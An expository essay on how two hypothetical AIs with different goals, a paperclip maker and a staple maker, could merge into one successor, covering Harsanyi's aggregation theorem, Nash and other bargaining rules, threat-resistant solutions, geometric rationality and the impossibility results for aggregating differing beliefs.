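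The axiom most at issue is independence, which says that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with a third in the same proportions. Giving up other axioms changes the result less. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) shows that for a finite group, expected total utility still represents the group's ranking even if some options cannot be compared and some differences are infinitely large, although the utilities may no longer be ordinary numbers.

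A group that gives up independence has to explain how it will keep to its plans, as the example of the successor that keeps flipping its coin shows. Any Pareto-optimal plan it chooses will still maximize a weighted sum, but that sum may not single out the plan. Where the frontier is straight, all the points along it maximize the same weighted sum, so the group needs another way to choose between them.

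### Whether the utilities have to measure welfare

Harsanyi wanted the theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that it doesn't. Its utilities come from choices between lotteries, and the theorem doesn't prove that they measure anyone's welfare.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with two people who could have 5 units of welfare each, or 10 and 0. Total welfare is 10 either way. But if each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, the utilities add up to about 4.5 for the equal split and 3.2 for the unequal one. Maximizing the sum of utilities then gives priority to the worse off, which conflicts with utilitarianism.

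Harsanyi replied that refusing to call these utilities welfare, while using them to represent people's interests, was a "camouflage operation". The philosopher Hilary Greaves sides with Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that before decision theory, the word "welfare" did not pick out any one numerical scale, so Harsanyi was free to propose one. But Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

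P and S don't need to settle this dispute. P wants the successor to choose as P would when only paperclips are at stake, and P's utility function describes those choices completely. If P also has welfare that its choices don't reflect, P isn't asking anyone to increase it. The objection therefore doesn't weaken the case for a weighted sum when the parties only want their preferences served. It does undermine any claim that the merger is good overall, since a paperclip maker may have no welfare at all.

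Sen's point also matters in practice, because a utility function that reflects an agent's attitude to gambles affects what the agent gets even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose that P comes to value the resource in proportion to its amount, while S keeps its square root. With both utilities scaled from 0 to 1, equal weights now give P 75% of the resource and S 25%, only because S dislikes risk. S can restore the even split by insisting on a weight of about 59 against P's 41, but it has to work out the consequences of the weights before agreeing to them.

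## How bargaining sets the weights

Harsanyi's theorem allows P and S any pair of positive weights, and each would like its own to be larger. Equal weights have no definite meaning until they agree on how to scale their utilities. They can agree on a common scale and then add their utilities, or they can choose a deal first and work out which weights produce it.

### Common scales

Range normalization sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, as the example of P and S has done so far. Its weakness is that each party's scale depends entirely on these two outcomes, even if nobody expects either of them. Suppose S can imagine a disaster so bad that the step from it up to having no staples is nine times as large as the step from no staples to having the whole resource. Setting the disaster at 0 shrinks the utility differences between S's other outcomes to a tenth of their former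 size, so equal weights then give P 99% of the resource.

Variance normalization uses all the outcomes. It divides each utility by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the utility varies across outcomes, given their probabilities. If the disaster has a chance of 1 in 10,000, and every split of the resource is otherwise equally likely, S keeps about 46%. The two methods can also disagree when there is no disaster. If P values the resource in proportion to its amount but S does not, variance normalization raises S's share under equal weights from 25% to 37.5%. But variance normalization needs probabilities for outcomes that the parties are still choosing between, and they have to agree on these too.

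Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, considered agents so far apart in the universe that they can never communicate. If they reason alike, each can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the others will cooperate too. Oesterheld suggested variance normalization for finding the common weights these agents need. One argument for variance normalization is that, when used in voting, it gives each voter the same chance of changing the result, under strong assumptions about what the voters don't know.

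In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Johannes Treutlein objects that maximizing the variance-normalized sum of utilities can leave a party worse off than if it had never cooperated. In his two-player example, player 1 can make a concession that lowers its own utility by 1 and raises player 2's by 3. Player 2 has no such concession to offer, because its favorite action is already the one player 1 likes best. If all four combinations of actions are equally likely, the two utilities have the same variance, so the method weights them equally and requires player 1's concession. Player 1 then loses 1 and gets nothing in return, so it would do better not to cooperate.

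Range normalization has the same fault, because it is based only on what the parties like and not on what each could get without the other. Once P's data center has raised P's chance of winning to 90%, P would rather fight than accept the even split that equal weights give it.

Money can sometimes provide a better scale. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes 100 tokens that Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If we scale both utilities from 0 to 1, the problem looks symmetric and the standard solutions give each person 50 tokens. This scaling hides whether Bob just reports bigger numbers or has much more at stake. If Bob can pay Alice, he should take every token and share the proceeds, which the post proposes splitting equally, at $500 million each. A commenter replied that this split ignores the value of Bob's better exchange rate. So people can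 still dispute how to divide the gain even when they share a currency, and P and S may not have a common currency.

### Nash's solution and the weights it implies

The other approach starts from the disagreement point, which here is war. If each AI is equally likely to win, war is worth 0.4 to each, and any weight for P between about 0.30 and 0.70 gives both more than that. At either end of this range, one AI gets only 16%, which it values the same as war. The AIs need a rule for choosing a weight within the range.

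The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains over the disagreement point. Call these gains g_P and g_S. Suppose a small change to the deal adds a to P's utility and b to S's, where either number may be negative. The product then changes by about a·g_S + b·g_P. If we divide this by g_P·g_S, we get

a/g_P + b/g_S.

No available change from the best deal increases u_P/g_P + u_S/g_S when the two gains are held at their values in that deal. The best deal therefore maximizes this weighted sum, in which each party's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its gain.

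With even odds, the gains are equal and so are the weights. If P would instead win a war with probability 0.75, war is worth 0.6 to P (0.75 × 0.8) and 0.2 to S. The product of their gains over war is largest when P gets about 70% of the resource, which gives P a utility of 0.834 and S a utility of 0.552. P therefore gains 0.234 and S gains 0.352. The weights are inversely proportional to these gains, so they are about 0.60 for P and 0.40 for S.

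P, the party that gains less, gets the larger weight. It gains less because it could do well without a deal, which also lets it hold out for more. Each party's gain multiplied by its weight comes to about 0.14, so the weights act as an exchange rate at which the two parties profit equally.

The rule also solves the problem of scale. If P multiplies its utilities by ten, its gain grows tenfold and its weight relative to S's falls to a tenth of what it was, so the deal stays the same.

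The weights differ from the odds of winning. If P and S copied the odds into the successor's goal, as a quick reading of Alexander's "60-40 mix" might suggest, P's weight would be 0.75 and P would get 90% of the resource. S would still prefer this to war, but its utility would be only 0.316.

Nash derived the product from four conditions. The deal must be Pareto-optimal, it must not depend on how the parties scale their utilities, and it must treat them alike if their positions are alike. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen must also leave the result unchanged. A more practical argument comes from a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two parties take turns making offers and each refusal carries some risk that the talks collapse. As that risk approaches zero, the offer they agree on approaches the Nash solution. In a variant where the parties are impatient,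 the more impatient one gets less. We can represent such differences by raising each party's gain to an exponent before multiplying the gains together, which multiplies that party's weight by the exponent.

### Other rules on the same example

Critics reject Nash's last condition more often than the others. Suppose the odds of war are even, but the agents cannot build a successor that gives staples more than half of the resource. The Nash solution is still an even split, although S has lost every deal that favored it and P has lost none. We might expect P to use this advantage in the negotiations.

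In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. When S can't get more than half, this rule raises P's share to about 61%. Without that limit, and with P 75% likely to win, P could get up to 0.98 before S would rather fight, and S could get up to 0.8 before P would. The rule then gives each party about 60% of its largest possible gain. Treutlein describes a version that bases the largest gain on each party's best possible outcome, whether or not the other side would accept it. That outcome has a utility of 1 for each party, and each gets half of its possible gain.

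*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* studies a rule that again uses range normalization, scaling each utility from 0 to 1 and maximizing the sum. For P and S, we can set war at 0 and the best deal the other side would accept at 1. The table compares these rules when P has a 75% chance of winning.

| Rule | P's weight | P's share | P's utility | S's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
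| No deal (war) | none | 64% or nothing | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Equal weights, scaled by the whole resource | 0.50 | 50% | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, best outcome of all | 0.57 | 64% | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, best acceptable deal | 0.60 | 68.6% | 0.828 | 0.560 |
| Nash | 0.60 | 69.5% | 0.834 | 0.552 |
| Relative utilitarian, scaled from war | 0.61 | 71.4% | 0.845 | 0.535 |
| Weights copied from the odds | 0.75 | 90% | 0.949 | 0.316 |

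*Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, connects several of these ideas. It starts with the CoCo value (short for cooperation and competition), which applies when the parties can pay each other in something both value in proportion to its amount. They choose the action with the largest total value, then use payments to split the gain over their fallback equally.

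If P and S valued the resource itself in this way, war would leave them with 48% and 16% on average. The CoCo value would split the missing 36% equally, giving P 66% and S 34%. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the same result here because the frontier is a straight line. With square-root utilities there is no such currency, but Diffractor treats the weights that each deal implies as imaginary prices and looks for a deal that gives both parties equal gains, measured at the prices that deal implies. If war is the only fallback, that deal is the Nash solution.

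The bargaining rules differ more when there are three or more parties. Treutlein considers two players with identical goals who bargain with a third over a surplus of 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the shared goal half of the surplus, as if only one player held it, and Treutlein thinks this is wrong. The Nash solution gives the shared goal two thirds, because the Nash product includes that gain once for each player who holds the goal. Under the Nash solution, however, an AI could increase its goal's weight by copying itself before bargaining, so the parties would first have to agree on who counts as a party.

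Some agents may also do better by merging without the rest. In another of Treutlein's examples, each of three players gets 3 without a deal. The Nash solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third 5.67, even though the third can do little for the others. The first two could get 5 each by making a deal without the third. So even if all three prefer a set of weights to having no deal, those weights may not keep all three in the merger.

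### How threats buy weight

When P's chance of winning a war rises from 50% to 75%, its share under the Nash solution rises by almost 20 percentage points. The two versions of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution differ by less than 5 points. P and S therefore have more to gain from changing what would happen in a war than from arguing over the rule. Either party can change this outcome by making war worse for the other.

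Suppose the odds are even again, and S plants explosives that will destroy three quarters of P's winnings if P wins. S gets nothing if it loses, with or without the explosives, so they don't make war any worse for S. P's winnings fall from 64% of the resource to 16%, and the value of war to P falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The Nash solution now gives S a weight of about 0.55 and 59% of the resource, even though the explosives have not gone off.

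P can respond by getting explosives too. War is then worth 0.2 to each, and the split returns to 50-50. But both have now paid for explosives, and a breakdown in the talks would do far more damage.

Nash analyzed this kind of contest in 1953. The players first choose what they will do if the talks fail, knowing that the payoffs from those choices will be the starting point for the Nash solution. Treutlein gives a game in which each player gets 3 if both do what is best for themselves. One player can threaten an action that would leave it with 2 and the other with −3. With that threat as the starting point, the Nash solution gives the threatening player 4.75 and the other 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would have received if neither had bargained.

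The CoCo value has the same problem. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor's follow-up, points out that the CoCo value rewards parties for inventing ways to hurt each other. If you gain the ability to take an action that you are indifferent to, but that the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not taking it.

Treutlein notes that such threats work only if the threatening party can commit to an action it would not want to carry out. People often can't, which limits the use of threats between them. AIs that can show each other their code may find it easier to commit, so the transparency that helps them keep promises could also make their threats more believable.

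### Telling extortion from bargaining

An obvious remedy is to ignore threats when calculating the gains. Treutlein thinks rational agents can reasonably refuse to give in to coercion, and so leave threats out of the disagreement point. This requires P and S to agree on what would have happened without the threat. P's data center, which will soon give it an advantage over S, shows why this is difficult. If P needs the data center to make paperclips, S can fairly pay it to build something else. If P is building it only to be paid to stop, this is extortion. The two cases can look identical from outside. The usual test is whether P would still build the data center if nobody could pay it to stop, but that situation never occurs.

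Diffractor suggests a fallback that both parties would want to follow if the talks failed. Each party's fallback has to be its best response to the other's, though they may coordinate using a shared random signal. This excludes threats that would hurt the party carrying them out, such as the one in Treutlein's game. It doesn't exclude S's explosives, because S has nothing left to lose when they go off. Diffractor also acknowledges that there are usually many such fallbacks, with no clear way to choose between them.

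Commenters on the post raised two further problems. An agent that can choose its policy in advance may do best by committing to the harmful action, so that its threat is no longer a bluff. Agents could also change their preferences before bargaining so that the fallback favors them. For example, an AI that can edit its own goals might make itself enjoy sabotage, which would turn a threat into an ordinary preference.

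Treutlein's suggestions for further study include Diffractor's later ROSE value, which is designed to resist threats. Roughly, it puts the parties in a random order, lets earlier parties take what they can while leaving later ones enough that they still cooperate, and averages the results over all orders. Under this rule, a party gains nothing from having a button that destroys the other's utility without lowering its own. A party that would gain a little from a harmful action can still demand about that much for not taking it, but that amount doesn't grow with the harm.

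P can also make extortion unprofitable without a perfect rule. Suppose S demands 59% of the resource, backed by its explosives, and P thinks an even split is right. P can commit to accepting the demand with 83% probability and otherwise going to war. S then expects about 0.705, slightly less than the 0.707 it would have had from an even split, so it has no reason to make the demand. P expects about 0.57, compared with 0.64 if it gave in and 0.2 if it always refused. Under this policy, P must accept a 17% chance of war after such a demand, even if S made an honest mistake about what was fair.

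"Safe Pareto improvements" are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone better off, whatever their original strategies were. They are meant to reduce the losses from failed bargaining. For example, P and S could agree to simulate the war if talks fail and to honor the result, while bargaining exactly as if the war would be real. Another method gives an agent a surrogate goal. P might come to care about keeping a certain marble white, just enough that a threat against the marble works slightly better than a threat against its paperclips. S would then threaten the marble, and if talks failed, P would lose a white marble instead of a factory.

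*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, 2024) summarizes a result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that agents have their own reasons to avoid catastrophic failures of this kind if they are transparent enough to each other. A surrogate goal makes failed threats less destructive, but it is meant to leave P's concessions unchanged, so S would still get the extra weight it had gained by its threat.

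An agent can also lose these options by committing too early. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, plans to test whether AI models endorse actions that unwisely rule out such improvements, or fail to consider them when they matter. It warns that training models to avoid this mistake could backfire, for example by making them delay commitments that would have helped.

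## When a weighted sum cannot give both sides a fair share

The bargaining rules assume that P and S can find weights that make the successor carry out the deal they agree on. This is true for square-root utilities, but with some other utilities the successor gives everything to one side under almost any weights.

### Goals that cannot be shared

In September 2008, two months after proposing mergers, Dai described a case in which they fail. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its product makes up at least 60% of the accessible universe, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or split the universe equally.

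Suppose a successor would have a 90% chance of reaching the target for paperclips if it tried, and an 89% chance for staples. With equal weights, it pursues paperclips and ignores staples. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. Raising the weight on staples to 51% reverses the problem, because the successor then pursues only staples. A deal is still possible if war would give each AI a 40% chance of success. Both would then prefer to let a fair coin decide which goal the successor pursues, since this gives them chances of 45% and 44.5%.

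The successor itself can't prefer the toss, because no expected-utility maximizer values a toss above the better of its two outcomes. Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the standard definition might refuse to merge into a rational successor but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. Dai suggested that standard decision theory was made for individuals and may not suit an agent that represents a group.

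Dai thought each AI should insist on a chance close to 50%. That makes sense if the two are equally strong, but an AI with only a 30% chance of getting its way by fighting should accept any lottery that gives it more than 30%.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives an example without thresholds. Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much of it they get. If their successor puts more weight on one person's utility, it gives that person all the cake. With exactly equal weights, it is indifferent to who gets the cake. It might divide the cake evenly, but it would give everything to one of them if that took even slightly less effort.

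P and S would have the same problem if each one's utility were proportional to its share of the resource. Each would then accept any share above 32%, but weights of 51-49 in P's favor would give P the whole resource. With square-root utilities, the same weights give P 52%.

When the Pareto frontier is curved, each ratio of weights picks out its own deal. But if part of it is straight, one ratio gives every deal on that part the same weighted sum, and any other ratio makes the successor prefer a deal at one end. An even split of the cake maximizes a weighted sum only when every other split does too, so the successor has no reason to choose the one its parents agreed on.

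### A lottery before the successor is built

To solve this, Vladimir Slepnev, who has written about mergers on LessWrong, proposed that the parties choose the successor's goal by lottery before they build it, so that it is still an ordinary maximizer. In Dai's case, they toss a coin and then build an AI that wants only paperclips or only staples. Both the paperclip AI and the staple AI can agree to this without violating expected utility theory, because each prefers a 45% chance of success to a 40% chance. The successor doesn't have to value the toss, because the toss happens before it is built.

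Slepnev's full recipe also covers frontiers that are partly straight and partly curved. The right weights are enough where the frontier is curved or has a corner. But when a straight stretch bends smoothly into a curve, no weights single out the point where the stretch ends, because the weights that fit this point also fit the whole stretch. The parties can reach it by adding a tie-breaking rule that picks, among the options that maximize the weighted sum, the one that is best for P. Favoring S instead gives the other end of the stretch. A lottery between these two successors can give the parties, on average, any point in between.

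For example, if P has a 75% chance of winning a war and both AIs value the resource in proportion to its amount, the Nash solution gives P 66% of it. The AIs can get the same expected utilities from a lottery with a 66% chance of a successor that breaks ties for P and a 34% chance of one that breaks them for S. They could instead build a successor that breaks ties with a 66-34 split, but that rule would apply only when the two products take exactly the same amount of resources to make.

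Ngo objects that a lottery gives one side priority permanently, and that the loser will be strongly tempted to back out. Another participant in the discussion replies that agents with truly proportional utilities shouldn't mind extreme results. Alice would trade half of the cake for an even chance of slightly more than a whole cake, and small differences in cost make such trades possible.

Suppose the resource lies in many separate regions. In each, the same material yields 10% more of one product than of the other, and paperclips and staples are equally likely to have the advantage. If the successor divides every region evenly, each AI gets 0.525 on average (half of the resource, at an average yield of 1.05). If it uses each region for the product with the higher yield there, each AI gets about half of the regions at a yield of 1.1, or 0.55. Both do better, and if there are enough regions,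 neither takes much risk. An ordinary successor with equal weights allocates the regions this way, so P and S don't need a lottery.

The differences in cost also make the outcome less sensitive to the exact weights. In this example, P's weight can be anything between about 47.6% and 52.4% without changing any decision, but at 53% P gets every region. Ngo accepts the logic of the reply but thinks it fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. P and S would have to know roughly how the costs vary before setting the weights, and a modest error could leave one of them with nothing. Ngo would prefer that the parties agree on procedures that give each of them some control over later decisions, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece.

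### Garrabrant's geometric average

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, geometric rationality, drops the requirement that a group maximize expected utility. Instead, the group scores each plan by the geometric average of its members' expected utilities. For two equal members, this is the square root of the product of their expected utilities. If members have unequal influence, the group raises each member's expected utility to a power that reflects that member's influence. The rule needs a zero point for each utility. If the zero is the disagreement point, the rule picks the same deal as the Nash solution, but the group keeps using the rule for all its later decisions.

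This rule favors lotteries and compromises where a weighted sum can't. In Dai's case, it ranks a fair coin toss above achieving either goal for certain, because a plan that gives one side no chance scores 0. In the cake case, it divides the cake evenly, and still does so if cake for Bob becomes slightly easier to provide.

Fairness here means giving up the independence axiom, since a third possibility can change how the group ranks the other two. Garrabrant illustrates this with a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only choices, they would move to Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would be much better for him than Boston and about as good as Boston for Alice. They plan to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't. Bob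 does so well from the likely outcome that it seems fair to let Alice have her way in the unlikely one.

Garrabrant gives no numbers, but those below fit the story.

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Boston | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| California | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.300 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.279 |
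| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |

When a couple compares only Boston and Atlanta, Boston is the better choice, but Atlanta is the better fallback when California is likely. If the couple maximized a weighted sum, they would rank the two cities the same way in both situations.

### Can such a couple be exploited?

The usual defense of independence is that people who violate it will pay money and get nothing for it. Suppose Alice and Bob start with Boston as their fallback. A trader charges them a dollar to change it to Atlanta, which they prefer while California is still likely. Then the job falls through. If they compare the two cities afresh, they prefer Boston and pay another dollar to change back. They have then spent two dollars to end up with their original fallback. Gustafsson (2022) argues that traps like this, called money pumps, can be used to defend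 every axiom of expected utility theory.

The essay *On The Independence Axiom* points out that this trap works only on agents that change their minds halfway. It draws on the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 proof that independence follows from two conditions: agents carry out the plans they make, and at each step they consider only what can still happen. An agent that keeps the first condition but drops the second can refuse the trader's second offer. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

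Alice and Bob could also avoid the trap by predicting their own behavior. If they know that they will choose Boston once the job falls through, they can make it the fallback from the start and pay nobody. But their plan then scores 0.270 instead of the 0.279 they could have had. Garrabrant prefers the resolute answer and adds that even if the couple had never discussed a fallback, they should follow the one they would have chosen if they had thought about it in time.

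A group can also lose out with no trader involved. Suppose P and S value the resource in proportion to its amount, and a discovery will let the same material yield 10% more of one AI's product everywhere, with each product equally likely to benefit. A successor that waits for the discovery and then maximizes the geometric average divides the resource evenly, which gives each AI an expected utility of 0.525. If it had committed in advance to make only the product with the higher yield, each would have expected 0.55. The geometric average favors this commitment when the successor applies it to complete plans, but without resolute choice the rule leaves both AIs worse off in expectation.

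Resolute choice requires us to decide which moment's expectations should count. For a person or a society, any choice of moment seems arbitrary, since we could always pick an earlier one. But P and S have a natural starting point in the date of the merger, when each gave up its assets in return for particular prospects.

One critic of the couple's plan argued that they would do better to move to Boston and have Bob compensate Alice. Garrabrant replied that the example assumes Bob can't do so efficiently, and that if the two could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities at that rate.

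A stronger criticism is that the couple may not need the geometric average once they have made their plan. With the numbers in the table, a weighted-sum maximizer that gives Alice any weight between about 67% and 82% will choose California if it can and Atlanta otherwise. Any complete plan that the geometric average selects also maximizes some weighted sum, though a straight frontier may also require a lottery. Alice and Bob could therefore use the geometric average to choose a plan, then hand it to a successor that maximizes a weighted sum. This successor would behave differently from one that maximizes the geometric average only when it faced a choice that the plan did not cover.

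### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. *Social welfare functions and fairness* (Karni 1996) illustrates it with two people who have equal claims to a single indivisible good. Society is indifferent about which of them gets it. Tossing a coin still seems better than just giving it to one of them, but a weighted sum of utilities ranks the coin toss equal to giving the good to either person outright.

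Karni answers by counting the procedure as part of the outcome. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother of two has one ticket to Disney World. She could toss a coin in another room and announce the result, or toss it in front of the children. The chances are the same, but she may prefer to let them see that the procedure is fair. If the children care about this too, "getting the ticket by a fair toss" and "getting the ticket because Mom said so" are different outcomes with different utilities. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to lotteries over procedures and again gives a weighted sum. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal instead weakened the independence axiom for society's preferences. The formula they derived includes both people's expected utilities and products of those utilities, and it can favor the coin toss.

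The coin toss raises the same difficulty as the successor that keeps flipping its coin. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025), reply that a second toss would make the first unfair. Suppose heads gives the good to Bobbie and tails gives it to Robbie. If the parties toss again whenever the coin lands heads, Robbie's overall chance is three quarters (a half from the first toss and a quarter from the second) and Bobbie's is one quarter. They argue that a fair chance can have value in itself, even to the person who loses. Someone who cares about fair chances therefore has a reason to honor the result, because ignoring it would destroy the benefit the toss provided.

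Diamond's objection applies less to P and S, which care only about paperclips and staples. P values a fair toss no more than any other process that gives it the same chance of success. It agrees to the toss because S would not merge without it. If the parties do value fair treatment, as people often do, they can follow Karni and include that value in their utility functions before they merge.

### What the parties can foresee

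A single lottery is therefore enough for Dai's two AIs, because they know what they are choosing between, care only about results, and can agree on the odds. The successor does not need to care about fairness afterwards. If the frontier is curved, or if costs vary independently across many regions, P and S do not even need the lottery.

P and S may want a lasting rule if they can't foresee the choices their successor will face. Suppose each values the resource in proportion to its amount, and they merge with equal weights because they expect paperclips and staples to need similar amounts of material. The successor then finds a way to make three times as many staples from the same material, but no such improvement for paperclips. A weighted-sum successor turns everything into staples. One that follows Garrabrant would ask what P and S would have agreed to if they had thought of this possibility.

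The answer depends on what they would have believed. If they had thought such a discovery was certain and equally likely to favor either product, both would have wanted the lucky side to take everything, because each would then expect 1.5 instead of the 1 expected from an even split. P would still get nothing. If they had known that only staples could benefit, the geometric average would have given each half of the resource. Garrabrant's rule could protect P in the second case, but the successor would have to judge what its parents would have thought about something that never occurred to them. P and S would find that judgment much harder to check in advance than a pair of weights.

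## Merging AIs that hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties accept the same probabilities. Two AIs with different designs and histories may disagree about probabilities, and this can prevent a merger even when it would be easy to serve both AIs' goals.

### The locked safe

In an example Dai gave in 2008, two AIs find an alien artifact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ.

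If the AIs stay separate, each spends its dollar and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45% probability. Each guess is worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 to the successor, so it tries neither combination. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

The AIs disagree because they have different priors, the probabilities they held before making any observations, so sharing their data would not resolve the disagreement.

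The refusal depends on what else is at stake. Each AI expects to lose 0.7 by merging (2.7 minus 2). If the merger also prevented a war in which each would lose more than that, both would accept it. They could also open the safe first and merge afterwards, if a day's delay isn't dangerous. But a successor that runs everything will constantly face questions on which the original AIs disagree, and they can't settle all of them before merging.

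### Why no single set of beliefs will do

Economists and statisticians have proved several theorems showing that no rule for combining beliefs, including averaging, would satisfy both AIs.

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers a group that forms its beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone, then maximizes expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that if the group must adopt any belief all its members share and make only Pareto-optimal choices, the only rules that work copy the beliefs of one member, called a dictator.

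In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish dropped the requirement that the group combine beliefs and values separately. They found that if two agents differ in both, the only expected-utility maximizer that respects every strict preference they share is a copy of one of them. Their proof assumed that a prize has the same value whatever the circumstances in which it arrives. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* relaxed this assumption and still found that a compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions.

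Philippe Mongin proved the most general of these results in 1995, using Leonard Savage's axioms, under which an agent's choices reveal both its utilities and its probabilities. Suppose the members and the group all obey these axioms, and the members differ enough in beliefs and goals. If the group only has to respect unanimous strict preferences, it must copy one member's beliefs or one member's utilities. If it must also be indifferent whenever all members are, and prefer any option that some members prefer and none oppose, no group can meet all the conditions. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, write that this result also cast doubt on the common practice of judging financial markets by whether everyone expects to gain from them.

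The reasoning behind the theorems is short if some options affect only one party. Suppose P assigns an event E a probability of 90% and S assigns it 10%. Harsanyi's theorem, applied to coin tosses and other lotteries with undisputed odds, implies that the successor's utility must be a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The successor must also assign some probability q to E.

Suppose two options leave S's outcome unchanged, but one gives P a utility of 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, while the other gives P 0.5 for certain. P prefers the gamble and S is indifferent, so the successor should prefer the gamble, which requires q to be above 0.5. If the same choice affects only S, S prefers the certain 0.5, so the successor should too, which requires q to be below 0.5. No value of q meets both conditions. The conflict can be avoided only by giving one party a bargaining weight of 0, which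 makes the successor indifferent between options that affect only that party.

The same argument works even if the parties' beliefs differ only slightly. If P gave E a probability of 51% and S gave it 50%, the guaranteed payoff could be 0.505. But the argument also requires the parties to have different goals. If they had the same utility function, a successor with averaged beliefs would respect every preference they share, because its expected utility for each option would be the average of theirs.

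### Agreement for opposite reasons

Under the theorems, the successor must either give up maximizing expected utility with one set of beliefs or sometimes override a preference that both parents share. Mongin argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) that some shared preferences don't deserve respect.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the best-known example. Two gentlemen have arranged to duel the next morning, and each can still call it off. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each believes he has at least an 85% chance of winning, so the duel's expected utility to him is at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, and both prefer to fight.

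But one of them will win and the other will die, so the average of their utilities after the duel is −2 whoever wins. A successor that weighted their utilities equally would therefore refuse to fight, whatever it believed about their chances. The gentlemen agree to the duel only because they disagree about both who will win and who ought to win, and these disagreements cancel out. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

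Dai's safe has the same structure. At most one of the two guesses is right, so spending two dollars to try both earns at most 3, when the same two dollars would have earned 4 elsewhere. If we count the AIs equally, anyone with a single set of beliefs must conclude that the two AIs together lose at least 1. Each AI would accept this calculation but expects the other to bear the loss.

Mongin considers an observer who must rank options on society's behalf. The observer needs reasons for the ranking, and a bare preference is not a reason, so the reasons must come from the people themselves. If their reasons conflict, the observer has no basis for accepting the conclusion they share. Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbor. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life.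 The rest want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. An international organization that would pay for the bridge should not treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

The problem also arises when people choose rules. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), people who favor an amendment and people who oppose it all support a two-thirds voting rule, because each side believes that more than two thirds of the voters share its view.

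Mongin also showed that such cases arise whenever beliefs differ and tastes conflict. Suppose that P puts the chance of rain at 60% and S puts it at 55%. Let E be the event that it rains and a spinner lands in a region covering 87% of its dial. P thinks E is more likely than not, with a probability of 52.2%, while S thinks it is less likely than not, with a probability of 47.9%. Both would therefore rather give P the whole resource if E happens, and S the whole resource if it doesn't, than do the reverse.

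### Averaging beliefs as well as utilities

Gilboa and colleagues respond by narrowing the Pareto condition. They require the group to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the members agree on the probabilities of each option's outcomes. This condition doesn't apply to duels, and it avoids the impossibility. They prove that a group meets the condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities. Extra conditions, like those for Harsanyi's theorem, keep the weights from being negative.

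The part about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. It is less obvious why a condition on probabilities everyone agrees on should also determine the group's probabilities where its members disagree. Suppose first that everyone gives some event a probability of one half. Then everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of one half.

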